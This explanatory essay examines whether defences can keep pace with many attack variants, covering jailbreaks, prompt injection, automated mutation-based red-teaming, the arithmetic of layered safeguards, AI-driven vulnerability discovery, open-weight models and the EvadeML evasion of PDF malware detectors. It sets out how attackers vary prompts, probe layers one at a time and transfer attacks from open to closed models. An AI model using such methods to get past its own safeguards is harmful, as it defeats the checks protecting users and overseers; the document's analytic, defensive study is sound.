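# Whether diverse defences can keep pace with many attack variants in adversarial machine learning

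## Attack variants, layered defences and what it means to keep pace

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and how to defend against them. Early work focused on spam filters and image classifiers, but much of it now concerns language models, which power chatbots and AI agents. Against any of these systems, an attacker can usually write the same attack in many variants and needs only one to work, so the defender has to stop them all. Defenders have responded by putting more reviewers on a system, stacking safeguards and training models on attacks. People disagree about how far these measures close the gap, partly because they disagree about what closing it would mean.

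### The basic terms

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* (2025), from the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), explains the idea with a program that sorts cats from dogs by the pointiness of their ears and the shape of their pupils. Training draws a boundary between the two. Real images have millions of numbers instead of two, but there is still a boundary, and an attacker looks for a small change that moves an image across it without looking odd to a person. In one well-known case, researchers put carefully designed stickers on a stop sign, and a car's vision system no longer recognised it.

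*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines untargeted and targeted attacks formally. A classifier C assigns a label C(x) to an input x whose true label is y. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for an altered input x′ that gets any wrong label, so that C(x′) ≠ y. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a particular wrong label y* and looks for an x′ with C(x′) = y*. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer generates, for example, thousands of images of stop signs with stickers on them, labels them correctly and trains the model on them.

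A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it or set it up to refuse. For example, a film club might set up a chatbot never to reveal endings. A member who gets it to reveal one by asking for a school essay on why the last scene works so well has jailbroken it. If the same approach works for nearly every film, it is a universal jailbreak.

Prompt injection comes from someone other than the person the model serves. The attacker puts instructions into material that the model reads in the course of its work, such as a web page or an email. Schneier and Raghavan, in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay, imagine a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and fries and adds an instruction to hand over the contents of the cash drawer. A human worker treats the whole sentence as an order for food, part of it silly.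 A language model receives the restaurant's instructions and the customer's words through the same channel and may act on both. (Schneier and Raghavan use the term for jailbreaks as well.)

Measuring any of this requires a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For an image classifier, the threat model can limit the attacker to changing each pixel by no more than a small amount. Threat models for language models rarely set such a tight limit. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) points out that language models have no single task to secure, that "harmful" is hard to define formally, and that researchers often let the attacker prompt the model in any way, or even retrain it.

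An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or tunes against a particular defence. If a spam filter blocks the word "lottery", a spammer who knows the rule writes "l0ttery". In a static test, the evaluator instead runs a collection of existing attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, treats passing a static test as necessary but of very limited value as evidence. *Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex* (2026) reports a static test in which researchers generated every variant once and saved it before testing any model. The paper notes that an attacker with live feedback might find ways through that the saved variants miss, so the measured blocking rates are upper bounds.

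Researchers disagree about how much knowledge and access to grant the attacker. According to the 2019 guide, there is no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) reply in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that the field now grants attackers far too much. They cite a published attack on a hospital system that flags suspicious look-ups of patient records, in which a doctor or nurse hides an improper look-up among requests that seem normal. With the complete access log, the attack succeeded for 77% of the improper look-ups and all of the covering requests. With only part of the log, the figures fell to 70% and 25%, and that part still contained about 24,700 requests a week, while a doctor would see perhaps 140.

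The guide has the better case on what attackers know. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975 that secrecy is unrealistic for any system with wide distribution. Eykholt and colleagues are more persuasive about the number of attempts, because most attacks need a lot of probing, which looks unusual, and many evaluations don't count detecting it as a success for the defender.

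### Where the variants come from

A mutation operator is a rule that turns one variant into another. For the film club's chatbot, the operators might be "reword the request", "misspell the title", "translate it into French" and "bury it in a longer question". *AdversaBench* (2026), an automated system for red-teaming (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), uses five operators: restating the request, adding a misleading distraction, recasting the task under a persona, appending conflicting requirements, and wrapping the request in a jailbreak-style template. Operators can be combined, so choosing one of five at each of five steps gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125 possible sequences from a single request, although many of the results will be near-copies of each other.

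The kind of operator matters as well as the number. *DeepSeek Robustness Against Semantic-Character Dual-Space Mutated Prompt Injection* (2026) compares changes to characters, changes to meaning, and mixtures of the two. Character changes are easy to make and may be enough against a filter that matches words. The mixtures were comparatively more useful against defences that depend more on meaning, and they produced more diverse and less predictable variants.

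Defenders can use the same tool. *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012) used mutation operators to generate many versions of a program that behave almost alike. It proposed running several versions side by side on the same input and passing on the result only if they agree, so that an attack on a flaw in one version would show up as a disagreement.

### Two opposed claims

One view is that enough defensive effort will cover the variants. Its best-known form is a maxim about open-source software, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that with enough reviewers every flaw is easy for somebody to spot. The maxim has lost some of its standing, and Open Source Security's *given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow* (2026) says it "wasn't ever really a thing". Adversarial training on many attacks relies on the same hope, as does defence-in-depth, which uses several safeguards,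 or layers, so that an attack has to pass all of them. Schneier's *Defense in Depth, Medieval Style* (2026) describes a fortification with a moat, a terrace 18 metres wide, an outer wall, another terrace, and then a main wall 12 metres high and 5 metres thick with 96 towers.

The opposing view reverses the maxim and holds that, given enough mutation operators, an attacker can easily find some hole in any fixed defence. A defence is fixed if it does not change while the attacker searches, and maintained if its owner updates it as new attacks turn up. The programmer Willison (2024) quotes Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher on these attacks, as saying that a model may refuse a question, but there are "a million and one ways" to ask it again.

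The inverted maxim claims both that a hole exists and that it is easy to find. Published work supports the first claim much more strongly than the second. Schneier and Raghavan write of an "endless array" of prompt injections that nobody can prevent universally, though they limit this to today's language models and say they do not know whether an immune one is possible. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) goes further and offers a proof that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. The June 2026 announcement of the result by NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, adds that the proof does not show how to find these prompts and leaves room to make systems hard to exploit. The maxim could therefore be false even if the theorem is true, because a hole might take a century to find.

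A much older argument bears on how easy attack is compared with defence. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson imagined a large program with a million bugs, each found on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy, the attacker, can test for 1,000 hours a year, so he finds about one bug a year. Brian, the defender, has the source code, a large staff and 10 million hours. Anderson credits Brian with finding 100,000 bugs, which gives him a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. But the stated hours give only 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, so the example is worse for Brian than Anderson made it. He would almost certainly miss Paddy's bug despite doing ten thousand times as much testing.

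The example assumes a huge stock of separate bugs, all equally hard to find, and Anderson lists possible ways around the problem. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs 100 helpers, which changes little. Removing a whole class of bugs with a single repair changes more, as does making the critical part of the system small enough to check completely. For attack variants, the corresponding question is whether a repair stops only one wording or every attack that works for the same reason.

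### The arithmetic of attempts and layers

Suppose one blind attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, so N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts, so that p = 0.001, an attacker has a 9.5% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts, 63% in 1,000 and 99.3% in 5,000. Someone typing by hand might give up before then, but a script can keep going. This is the simplest form of the argument that attackers have the advantage, and it assumes no skill on their part.

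Adding layers, by contrast, reduces the share of attacks that succeed. If each layer passes 10% of attacks and the layers fail independently, three layers together pass 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. ARI does the same calculation for five layers and gets 0.001%. Each layer the defender adds multiplies the attacker's work by ten.

| Independent layers, each passing 10% | Share of attempts that get through | Average attempts to first success | Chance of a success within 1,000 attempts |
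|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | almost 100% |
| 2 | 1% | 100 | 99.996% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 100,000 | 1% |

On these figures, the defender stays ahead of the attacker with fairly little effort. But adding layers also increases false refusals, the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. If each layer wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, independently of the others, five layers block 4.9%. That rate may be acceptable to a film club but not to a hospital.

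Both calculations assume independence and an attacker who learns nothing, and their results change greatly if either assumption fails. If three layers that each miss 10% of attacks all miss the same ones, the stack passes 10% rather than 0.1%. Attempts can also overlap, which helps the defender, because a hundred near-copies of a failed request are much less likely to succeed than a hundred independent attempts. Using a single p is also a simplification, because some requests are much harder to get through than others.

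Attackers do better when they can learn from earlier attempts. Four times in five, AdversaBench reuses the operator that has worked best so far on that category of request, and otherwise it picks one at random. The DeepSeek study adds that a defence which always replies in the same way may be giving the attacker a signal to optimise against. A combination lock shows how much such feedback can matter. A lock with three dials of ten digits each has 1,000 combinations. If it clicks whenever one dial is right, a thief can solve the dials in turn and needs at most 30 tries, because the tries for each dial are added rather than multiplied. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* describes an attack on language-model safeguards that works through the layers one at a time in the same way.

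### Three standards for keeping pace

"Keeping pace" can mean any of three things:

- (a) no successful variant exists;
- (b) finding a successful variant costs more than it is worth;
- (c) the defender finds and closes new variants before they do much harm.

The demand that no attack variant succeed is, in Saltzer and Schroeder's phrase, a "negative kind of requirement". Proving that a system meets it requires showing that the designers anticipated every possible threat. Current language models do not meet it. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies reported that testers had jailbroken every model they tried. Davies also reported real progress, and credited it to effort and investment more than to smarter models. A model can become much harder to jailbreak even if testers still succeed every time.

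Such progress is measured by the time or money an attacker must spend to succeed, which Saltzer and Schroeder call the "work factor". Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. A person typing one guess every ten seconds would need up to 53 days to find it, while a computer making a million guesses a second would need less than half a second, so a work factor means little without a threat model. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a first success is c/p. At one cent an attempt, the three-layer stack costs an average of $10 to break and the five-layer stack $1,000.

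The value of a successful attack is harder to estimate. According to NIST's announcement, an exploit that works on one company's system soon gets used on others with the same weakness. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, others can use it with no effort of their own. The defender therefore has to weigh the effort of discovering an attack against the value of every later use. Saltzer and Schroeder also worried that for many mechanisms nobody can calculate the work factor, because the attacker is waiting for a chance fault or looking for a mistake in an unknown place.

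The last standard is based on time and assumes that some attacks will succeed. The security writer Winn Schwartau writes it as P > D + R, where P is how long a protection holds, D is the time needed to detect the attack and R is the time needed to respond. In his example, robbers smash their way into a jewellery shop. The window offers no protection, and the alarm and the police together take 121 seconds, so robbers who leave within two minutes escape. Stronger glass or a faster patrol car would help. Eykholt and colleagues value layers for this reason, since a layer that eventually fails may still have given the defender time to react.

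This works only if the defender notices the attack and the harm takes time to build up. Saltzer and Schroeder saw value in recording break-ins, since a general who knows that the enemy has the battle plan can draw up another. But they found that computer systems rarely relied on such records, because a clever intruder can erase the traces. Some losses are also final, since no update can take back the ending once the chatbot has given it away.

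Developers of language models now work largely to this standard. According to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses*, the UK's AI safety institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within hours of testing, and the successor model, GPT-5.6, added detection systems and layers. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, although Willison (2026) cites the security specialist Kate Moussouris, who says the supposed jailbreak was essentially a request to fix some code. The US Commerce Department imposed export controls, the model went offline worldwide for a time, and Anthropic brought it back with an updated classifier, a separate model that screens for harmful content. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks that specific exploit in over 99% of cases, but this figure doesn't cover the variants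 attackers will try next.

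## Open-source software: whether many reviewers find flaws before attackers do

Anyone can read the source code of open-source software. Supporters have long argued that this makes the software more secure, because more people can look for flaws. Attackers can read the code too, so the argument depends on who finds a flaw first and how soon someone fixes it.

### Linus's law

The programmer Eric Raymond coined the maxim about eyeballs and named it Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux operating system. His *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999), has a fuller version: with enough testers and co-developers, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone".

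Raymond based this claim on how Torvalds developed Linux. In the early 1990s, Torvalds sometimes released a new version of the kernel, the core of the operating system, more than once a day. Each extra user runs a program in a slightly different way and brings different tools and habits of thought, so a bug that baffles one person may be easy for another. People hunting for bugs need to talk to a coordinating developer but rarely to each other, so adding more of them takes little extra coordination. Frequent releases also keep them from chasing bugs that somebody has already fixed.

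For open-source review to work, reviewers have to actually examine the code, look at different things, report the flaws they find and get them fixed. Torvalds told Raymond that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that "finding it is the bigger challenge".

Raymond was writing about bugs of every kind, but his account fits security flaws less well. If a bug crashes a program, users report it. Many security flaws cause no trouble until an attacker supplies the unusual input that triggers them, so ordinary use doesn't reveal them, however many users there are.

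### Why opening the code might make no difference

Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, argued that open and closed systems are equally secure under ideal conditions, because publishing the code makes finding flaws easier for attackers and testers by the same factor.

Suppose that bug i has a small chance Eᵢ of showing up in any one random test. The chance that nobody has found it after t tests is about e^(−Eᵢt). If developers fix every bug as soon as they find it, the failure rate on the next test is the sum over all the bugs:

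E(t) = Σ Eᵢ e^(−Eᵢt).

By then testers have found nearly all the bugs that are much more common than 1/t, and the bugs that are much rarer hardly ever appear. Most failures therefore come from bugs with a rate near 1/t. In a large program, bugs vary enormously in rarity. If the number with rates between ε and ε + dε is (K/ε)dε, where K depends on the quality of the original code, the sum becomes

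∫ ε (K/ε) e^(−εt) dε = K/t.

The average wait for a failure is then t/K, so doubling the testing only doubles the wait.

Now hide the source code, and suppose that this makes every bug λ times harder to find. Testers who do t tests get only t/λ tests' worth of results, and leave behind a program that would fail at a rate of λK/t for somebody with the source. But the attacker doesn't have the source either, and finds bugs at 1/λ of that rate:

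(1/λ) × (λK/t) = K/t.

The λ has cancelled. For an example with numbers, take K = 1, one test an hour, 10,000 hours of testing and λ = 5. (Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature systems.)

| Testers have the source | Attacker has the source | Testing is worth | Attacker's average time to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| No | No | 2,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
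| Yes | No | 10,000 hours | 50,000 hours |
| No | Yes | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours |

Anderson argues that a company gains little by testing with the source and selling the program without it, because outside testers, who don't have the source, soon do far more work than the company's staff. After 10,000 hours of in-house testing alone, an attacker without the source would need 5 × 10,000 = 50,000 hours. After a further million hours of outside testing, the attacker would need 50,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,050,000 hours. With open code and the same testing, the figure would be 1,010,000, so secrecy adds about 4% to the attacker's work.

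Even so, the attacker has a large advantage in Anderson's earlier example of a program with a million rare bugs, whether the code is open or closed.

The result also assumes that bugs are numerous and independent, that people find them at random and that developers fix them at once. Anderson expected real systems to break these conditions, and gave many examples:

- Repairs take time. One study found that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Customers also put off installing fixes that might break something, and most network attacks at the time used flaws for which a fix already existed.
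- Flaws come in families. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry looked at the processors that banks use to protect PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. A family of flaws can also help defenders, if one tool removes all of them.
- Some testers try harder. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed Star Trek, students in Germany had no legal way to watch it and put considerable energy into breaking the system.
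- Attention is uneven. Volunteers mostly fix what irritates them. Few of them will study the drivers for smartcard readers as closely as an enemy government might.
- Programmers may write better code when they know that others will read it, which lowers K.

Anderson compared Windows with Linux and saw signs of the last effect, or of better testing. Each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and should have been more reliable by the same factor. This is weak evidence, because the number of reported flaws also depends on how hard people look for them.

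### Heartbleed, xz and the Linux kernel

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that much of the web uses for encryption. One feature let a computer check that a connection was still open by sending a short message and asking for it back. The sender also stated the message's length, and OpenSSL didn't check that it was correct. A sender who overstated the length got back up to 64 kilobytes of whatever lay next in the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

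A reviewer accepted the code containing the Heartbleed bug into OpenSSL at the end of 2011, and it was released in March 2012. Teams at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found the bug independently, and it became public in April 2014. Within days, an attacker used it to steal about 900 social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency.

For those two years, anyone could read the code and a large share of the world's web servers used it, but OpenSSL had one full-time developer and very little money. Internet News' *Linus’ Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015) quotes Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, as saying of flaws like this that "the eyeballs weren't really looking". Two years was not unusually long. Schneier on Security's *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure* (2020) cites figures from GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, showing that vulnerabilities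 went undetected for over four years on average and then took just over a month to fix.

Someone using the name Jia Tan planted a backdoor in xz, a compression library found on most Linux systems. Jia Tan first contributed useful work for more than two years and became a co-maintainer, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the overworked original maintainer to hand over some control. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version that would let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected servers. The harmful code was hidden in test files, and the script that activated it was in the release packages but not in the public repository, where a reviewer would normally look.

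Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz and announced the backdoor on 29 March, five weeks after the first bad release and before it reached most stable versions of Linux.

Supporters of Linus's law can fairly cite Freund, an outsider who had the right tools and could read the code once he was suspicious. But he wasn't reviewing xz, and he might have missed a more efficient backdoor. Anderson's model also doesn't account for an attacker like Jia Tan, because it treats flaws as accidents that people find at random. Jia Tan chose a hiding place with reviewers in mind and had become one of the project's trusted reviewers.

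Two famous cases are not enough to test a statistical claim. Meneely and Williams (2009) tested Linus's law on the kernel of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. They used the log of changes to work out how many developers had changed each file and which developers worked together elsewhere, then compared this with the kernel's known vulnerabilities. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a vulnerability as files changed by fewer. Meneely and Williams (2010) added 18 months of kernel data and two other projects, the programming language PHP and the network analyser Wireshark. In all three projects, files changed by six or more developers were at least four times as likely to be vulnerable as files changed by fewer.

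These results are correlations. Busy files tend to be large and complicated, and people may search them harder, so more of their flaws become known. The studies also counted people who changed the code, while Raymond's argument is about people who test and read it. The studies are a good reason not to treat a long list of contributors as a sign of security, but they don't refute the law. Dirk Hohndel of the software company VMware, who defends the law in eSecurity Planet's *With So Many Eyeballs, Is Open Source Security Better?* (2018), says the difficulty is getting enough qualified reviewers.

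### AI reviewers and the repair backlog

Language models now provide many reviewers. Open Source Security reported in April 2026 that people using these models to search open-source projects were finding vulnerabilities everywhere they looked, and concluded that almost nobody had been looking before.

*Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded that year by mid-November, more than double the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck, the security company that supplied the count, says researchers found most of them with AI's help. In June, FIRST, an association of security response teams, was still forecasting about 66,000 for the year. FIRST attributed the rise to changes in how people find and report flaws, not to a general decline in software quality (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability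 forecast to 66,000 CVEs*).

Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of the recorded flaws, but that share has held steady, so the number of exploited flaws has doubled along with the total. Greig (2026), writing for The Record, reports that Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. Google must define exploitation much more narrowly than VulnCheck, since 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400, but both counts are rising.

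The best public record of what happens after a flaw is found comes from Anthropic, which has been scanning open-source projects with its Claude models, including Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
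| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled because Anthropic reported between six and seven new flaws for each one patched. Anthropic had another 32,879 candidate flaws (37,966 − 5,087) that it had not reported, some of them duplicates or false alarms.

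A lower count has received more attention. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that Anthropic's public ledger marks only 217 flaws as fixed, while maintainers have received another 4,866. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the two counts and found that the 217 includes only flaws with the status "fixed" in the ledger, and the 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix.

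The choice of count affects the trend even more. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between September and November. The dashboard's count of patches rose by 208, from the 421 that Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) noted in September. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the models, so neither is a neutral judge. Even on Anthropic's figures, seven in eight reported flaws have no known patch.

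Torvalds thought finding flaws was the harder part, and GitHub's figures for 2020 supported this view. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the limit is now how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch the flaws AI finds. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, told an audience in October that assessing a vulnerability report takes hours to days, while the repair is usually quick. His slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), describe AI as great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context. In November, an Anthropic scanner that curl had signed up for sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The scanner rated 44 of them as low severity, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). Somebody who knew the program still had to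 examine every one, and by the time of Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 14 November 2026, the project had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered almost all the rest ordinary bugs.

Paid staff can repair flaws much faster. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using another Anthropic tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to the companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. TNW (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was putting $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, to pay for patching and for designs that prevent whole classes of attack.

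Curl has tried to recruit more people instead. Since 26 October it has required researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) attributes this change entirely to the flood of reports. Newcomers began sending in fixes for the reported flaws, and *Daniel's week* of 21 November 2026 says that curl had merged code from more than 200 people that year, a record. Linus's law applies here to repairs, although Stenberg now spends more of his time checking other people's code.

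Finding flaws still matters, even in code as heavily reviewed as curl's. Anthropic reported a high-severity flaw in curl in the autumn. At that point, the project had published only two other flaws of that severity since 2021, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026).

How much a repair is worth depends on whether attackers would have found the same flaw. Anderson describes an argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that publishing fixes may do net harm if attackers wouldn't have found most of the flaws themselves. In that case, patched copies become barely safer, while attackers can learn from the fix how to break into every unpatched copy. Google's researchers say that attackers are getting better at this, using AI to study patches.

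However, there are signs that searchers with similar tools find the same flaws. Stenberg complains that this produces duplicate reports, and VulnCheck describes a flaw in OpenSSL that the security company AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the 1,654 duplicates in the company's ledger as repeats of its own findings, so they are not evidence that separate searchers find the same flaws, although VulnCheck treats them as such. If attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws, fast repair helps defenders much more than in Anderson's example of a million rare bugs.

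AI may also end the equivalence between open and closed code. Anderson expected outside testers to do far more testing than a company's own, but a company can now run as many AI reviewers on its private source as it can afford. In the earlier example, raising in-house testing from 10,000 hours to a million would make the attacker's task take three times as long as with open code. This advantage would shrink if AI also made programs easier to analyse without their source.

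### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download and run it. Outsiders can then examine the model's internals and test it as much as they like, which they can't do with a closed model available only through a company's servers.

But weights are much harder to review than source code, so Raymond's law that the fix will be obvious to someone often doesn't hold for them. A programmer who understood Heartbleed could find the missing check and add it in a few lines. Someone who finds a jailbreak usually can't identify the weights responsible, and a model retrained to refuse that request may still comply with similar ones.

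Developers also can't recall released copies of a model. Ordinary software already has some of this problem. A large US power company asked Stenberg to update an old copy of curl's library on its Windows machines, and he had to refuse because only the maker of whichever application had installed it could safely do so. But the power company wanted the update, and users of an open-weight model might want one too if the danger is prompt injection, where they are the victims. With a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and has good reason to keep the old version. Users can also retrain their copy to stop it refusing requests.

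In Anderson's model, testing makes a system safer only because each discovery leads to a repair. Without repairs, the failure rate stays at its starting value, Σ Eᵢ, however many people test the system. If an owner never updates their copy, outside scrutiny can therefore only help attackers of that copy, though it may help the developer build a safer successor.

According to CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (September 2026), attacks found by studying open-weight models can also work on closed ones. Zou, Wang and colleagues showed this in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They used small open models to search automatically for text that would defeat refusals when added to a request. The text often worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 too, but very rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2.

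When an attack does transfer, the attacker can make thousands of attempts unobserved on a private copy and only a few on the real target, which weakens any defence that relies on noticing repeated probing. The developer of the closed model can run the same search first and block what it finds. It can also get outside scrutiny through paid and public red-teaming without publishing the weights, and can change its safeguards for every user at once after an attack succeeds.

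## PDF malware detectors against automatically mutated files

PDF files provided an early practical test of the claim that enough mutation operators defeat any fixed defence. A PDF can carry malware because the programs that open PDFs have bugs. The attacker puts code in the file, often JavaScript, which exploits a bug and takes control when the victim opens the file. Many detectors use machine learning to classify a file as malicious or benign before anyone opens it. *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) presents EvadeML, a program that mutates a malicious PDF until a detector classifies it as benign.

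### The detectors and the search

A PDF is a tree of objects, such as pages, fonts, images and scripts, that branch out from a root. Xu and colleagues attacked two detectors that examine this structure without running the file. PDFrate computes features such as the number of fonts and the average length of an object, and passes them to 1,000 decision trees. Its score is the share of decision trees that classify the file as malicious, and it normally flags a file that scores above 0.5. Hidost records which of 6,087 common paths through the object tree the file contains. Its score is the file's distance from a boundary between malicious and benign. Hidost's developers designed it to resist evasion, and reported that the strongest imitation of benign files they could think of raised the number of missed files only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000.

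EvadeML starts from a seed, a malicious file that the detector catches, and works as follows:

1. It makes 48 variants. Each object in the tree has a 10% chance of mutation, which means that EvadeML deletes it, replaces it or inserts another object after it. The new objects come from three benign PDFs.
2. It opens each variant in a vulnerable version of Acrobat Reader on a virtual machine, and checks that the file still tries to contact the same internet addresses as the seed.
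3. It gets the detector's score for each variant. Against PDFrate, a working variant's fitness is 0.5 minus the score, so a positive fitness means that the variant has evaded the detector. A variant that no longer works gets the lowest possible fitness.
4. If no working variant has got through, it keeps the fittest, replaces the broken ones with the seed or with earlier good variants, and mutates again, for up to 20 generations.

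EvadeML also saves the sequences of mutations that succeeded or came closest, and tries them on other seeds.

Xu and colleagues began with an archive of 10,980 malicious PDFs and kept 500 that behaved maliciously on the virtual machine and that both detectors caught. Their conference slides compare the detectors' ordinary test results with the results under attack.

| | PDFrate | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
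| Accuracy on ordinary test files | 99.76% | 99.96% |
| Malicious test files missed | 0% | 0.56% |
| Seeds with an evasive variant | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Evasive variants found | 16,985 | 2,859 |
| Search time on one desktop PC | under 6 days | about 2 days |
| Average time per seed | 16 minutes | 5 minutes |

Against PDFrate, a single mutation was enough to evade detection for 162 of the 500 seeds, although the hardest seeds needed hundreds. Against Hidost, one sequence of 85 mutations worked on 198 seeds, and a sequence of 61 worked on 334. An attacker who has found such a sequence can reuse it on new malware with little extra work. The 85 mutations changed only 23 of Hidost's features, so many of the mutations were redundant.

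*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports a bug in EvadeML that gave the detector the wrong features, so the Hidost results need correcting. With the bug fixed, the attack found evasive variants for 84 of 100 seeds rather than all 100. The counts for single sequences may also be wrong. Hidost was still a weak defence, and an updated version did worse, with evasive variants for 98 of the 100 seeds.

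### Why high accuracy did not predict this

The ordinary test used files from the same sort of collection as the training files, and the people who wrote that malware were not trying to evade these detectors. They seldom put text in their files, so a PDF without fonts was probably malicious, and PDFrate learned to rely on this. In one case, EvadeML inserted pages from a benign file, which raised the number of fonts from 0 to 70 and lowered PDFrate's score from 0.998 to 0.43, with the font count contributing more to the drop than any other feature. The malware still worked because it had never depended on the absence of fonts.

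Accuracy measures how often a detector classifies existing files correctly. Even a very accurate detector may misclassify many possible files, and an attacker looks for a new file among these.

A static test can mislead in the same way. *Classifiers Under Attack* (Evans, 2017) describes sending the variants that had evaded Hidost to Gmail's malware scanner, which let through only a handful of the 500. After two simple changes to the files, 179 of 380 got through. Among the research detectors, variants made against Hidost evaded PDFrate for 388 seeds, but those made against PDFrate evaded Hidost for only two.

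### What the search has to know

The detector's score guides the search, like the click in the combination lock described earlier. Without it, the search cannot rank a variant that scores 0.51 above one that scores 0.99, so it cannot build on partial progress. Xu and colleagues thought that hiding the score or adding noise to it might make their method infeasible.

Dang, Huang and Chang (2017), in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, developed a search method that doesn't need the detector's numerical score and tested it on the same 500 seeds. Their program keeps altering a file and counts how many steps it takes for the detector to change its verdict, and how many for the malware to stop working. It then uses these counts to score the file. Hiding the detector's score therefore doesn't remove the feedback, as long as the attacker can submit enough files and learn the verdict on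 each.

The attacker also has to check that the malware still works, since the easiest way to make a malicious file look benign is to delete the harmful part. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) attacked their neural-network detectors by changing a file's list of features directly, without building a file. On average, the detectors withstood this attack for only 0.62% of the malicious files. When the researchers built real PDFs from the altered features and counted only those that were still malicious, the figure rose to 94.25%.

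This check took up most of EvadeML's running time, but it is easier than detecting malware. The attacker knows exactly what the malware should do and only has to test whether the mutated file does it, while the detector has to recognise malware of any kind.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

Smutz and Stavrou (2016) proposed a defence for their own detector, PDFrate, in *When a Tree Falls*, presented at the same conference as Xu and colleagues' EvadeML. Each of PDFrate's decision trees is trained on a random part of the training files and features. The trees tend to agree on files that resemble the training data and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The defence therefore adds a third verdict, "uncertain", for files that between 25% and 75% of the trees vote "malicious". These files go for closer inspection.

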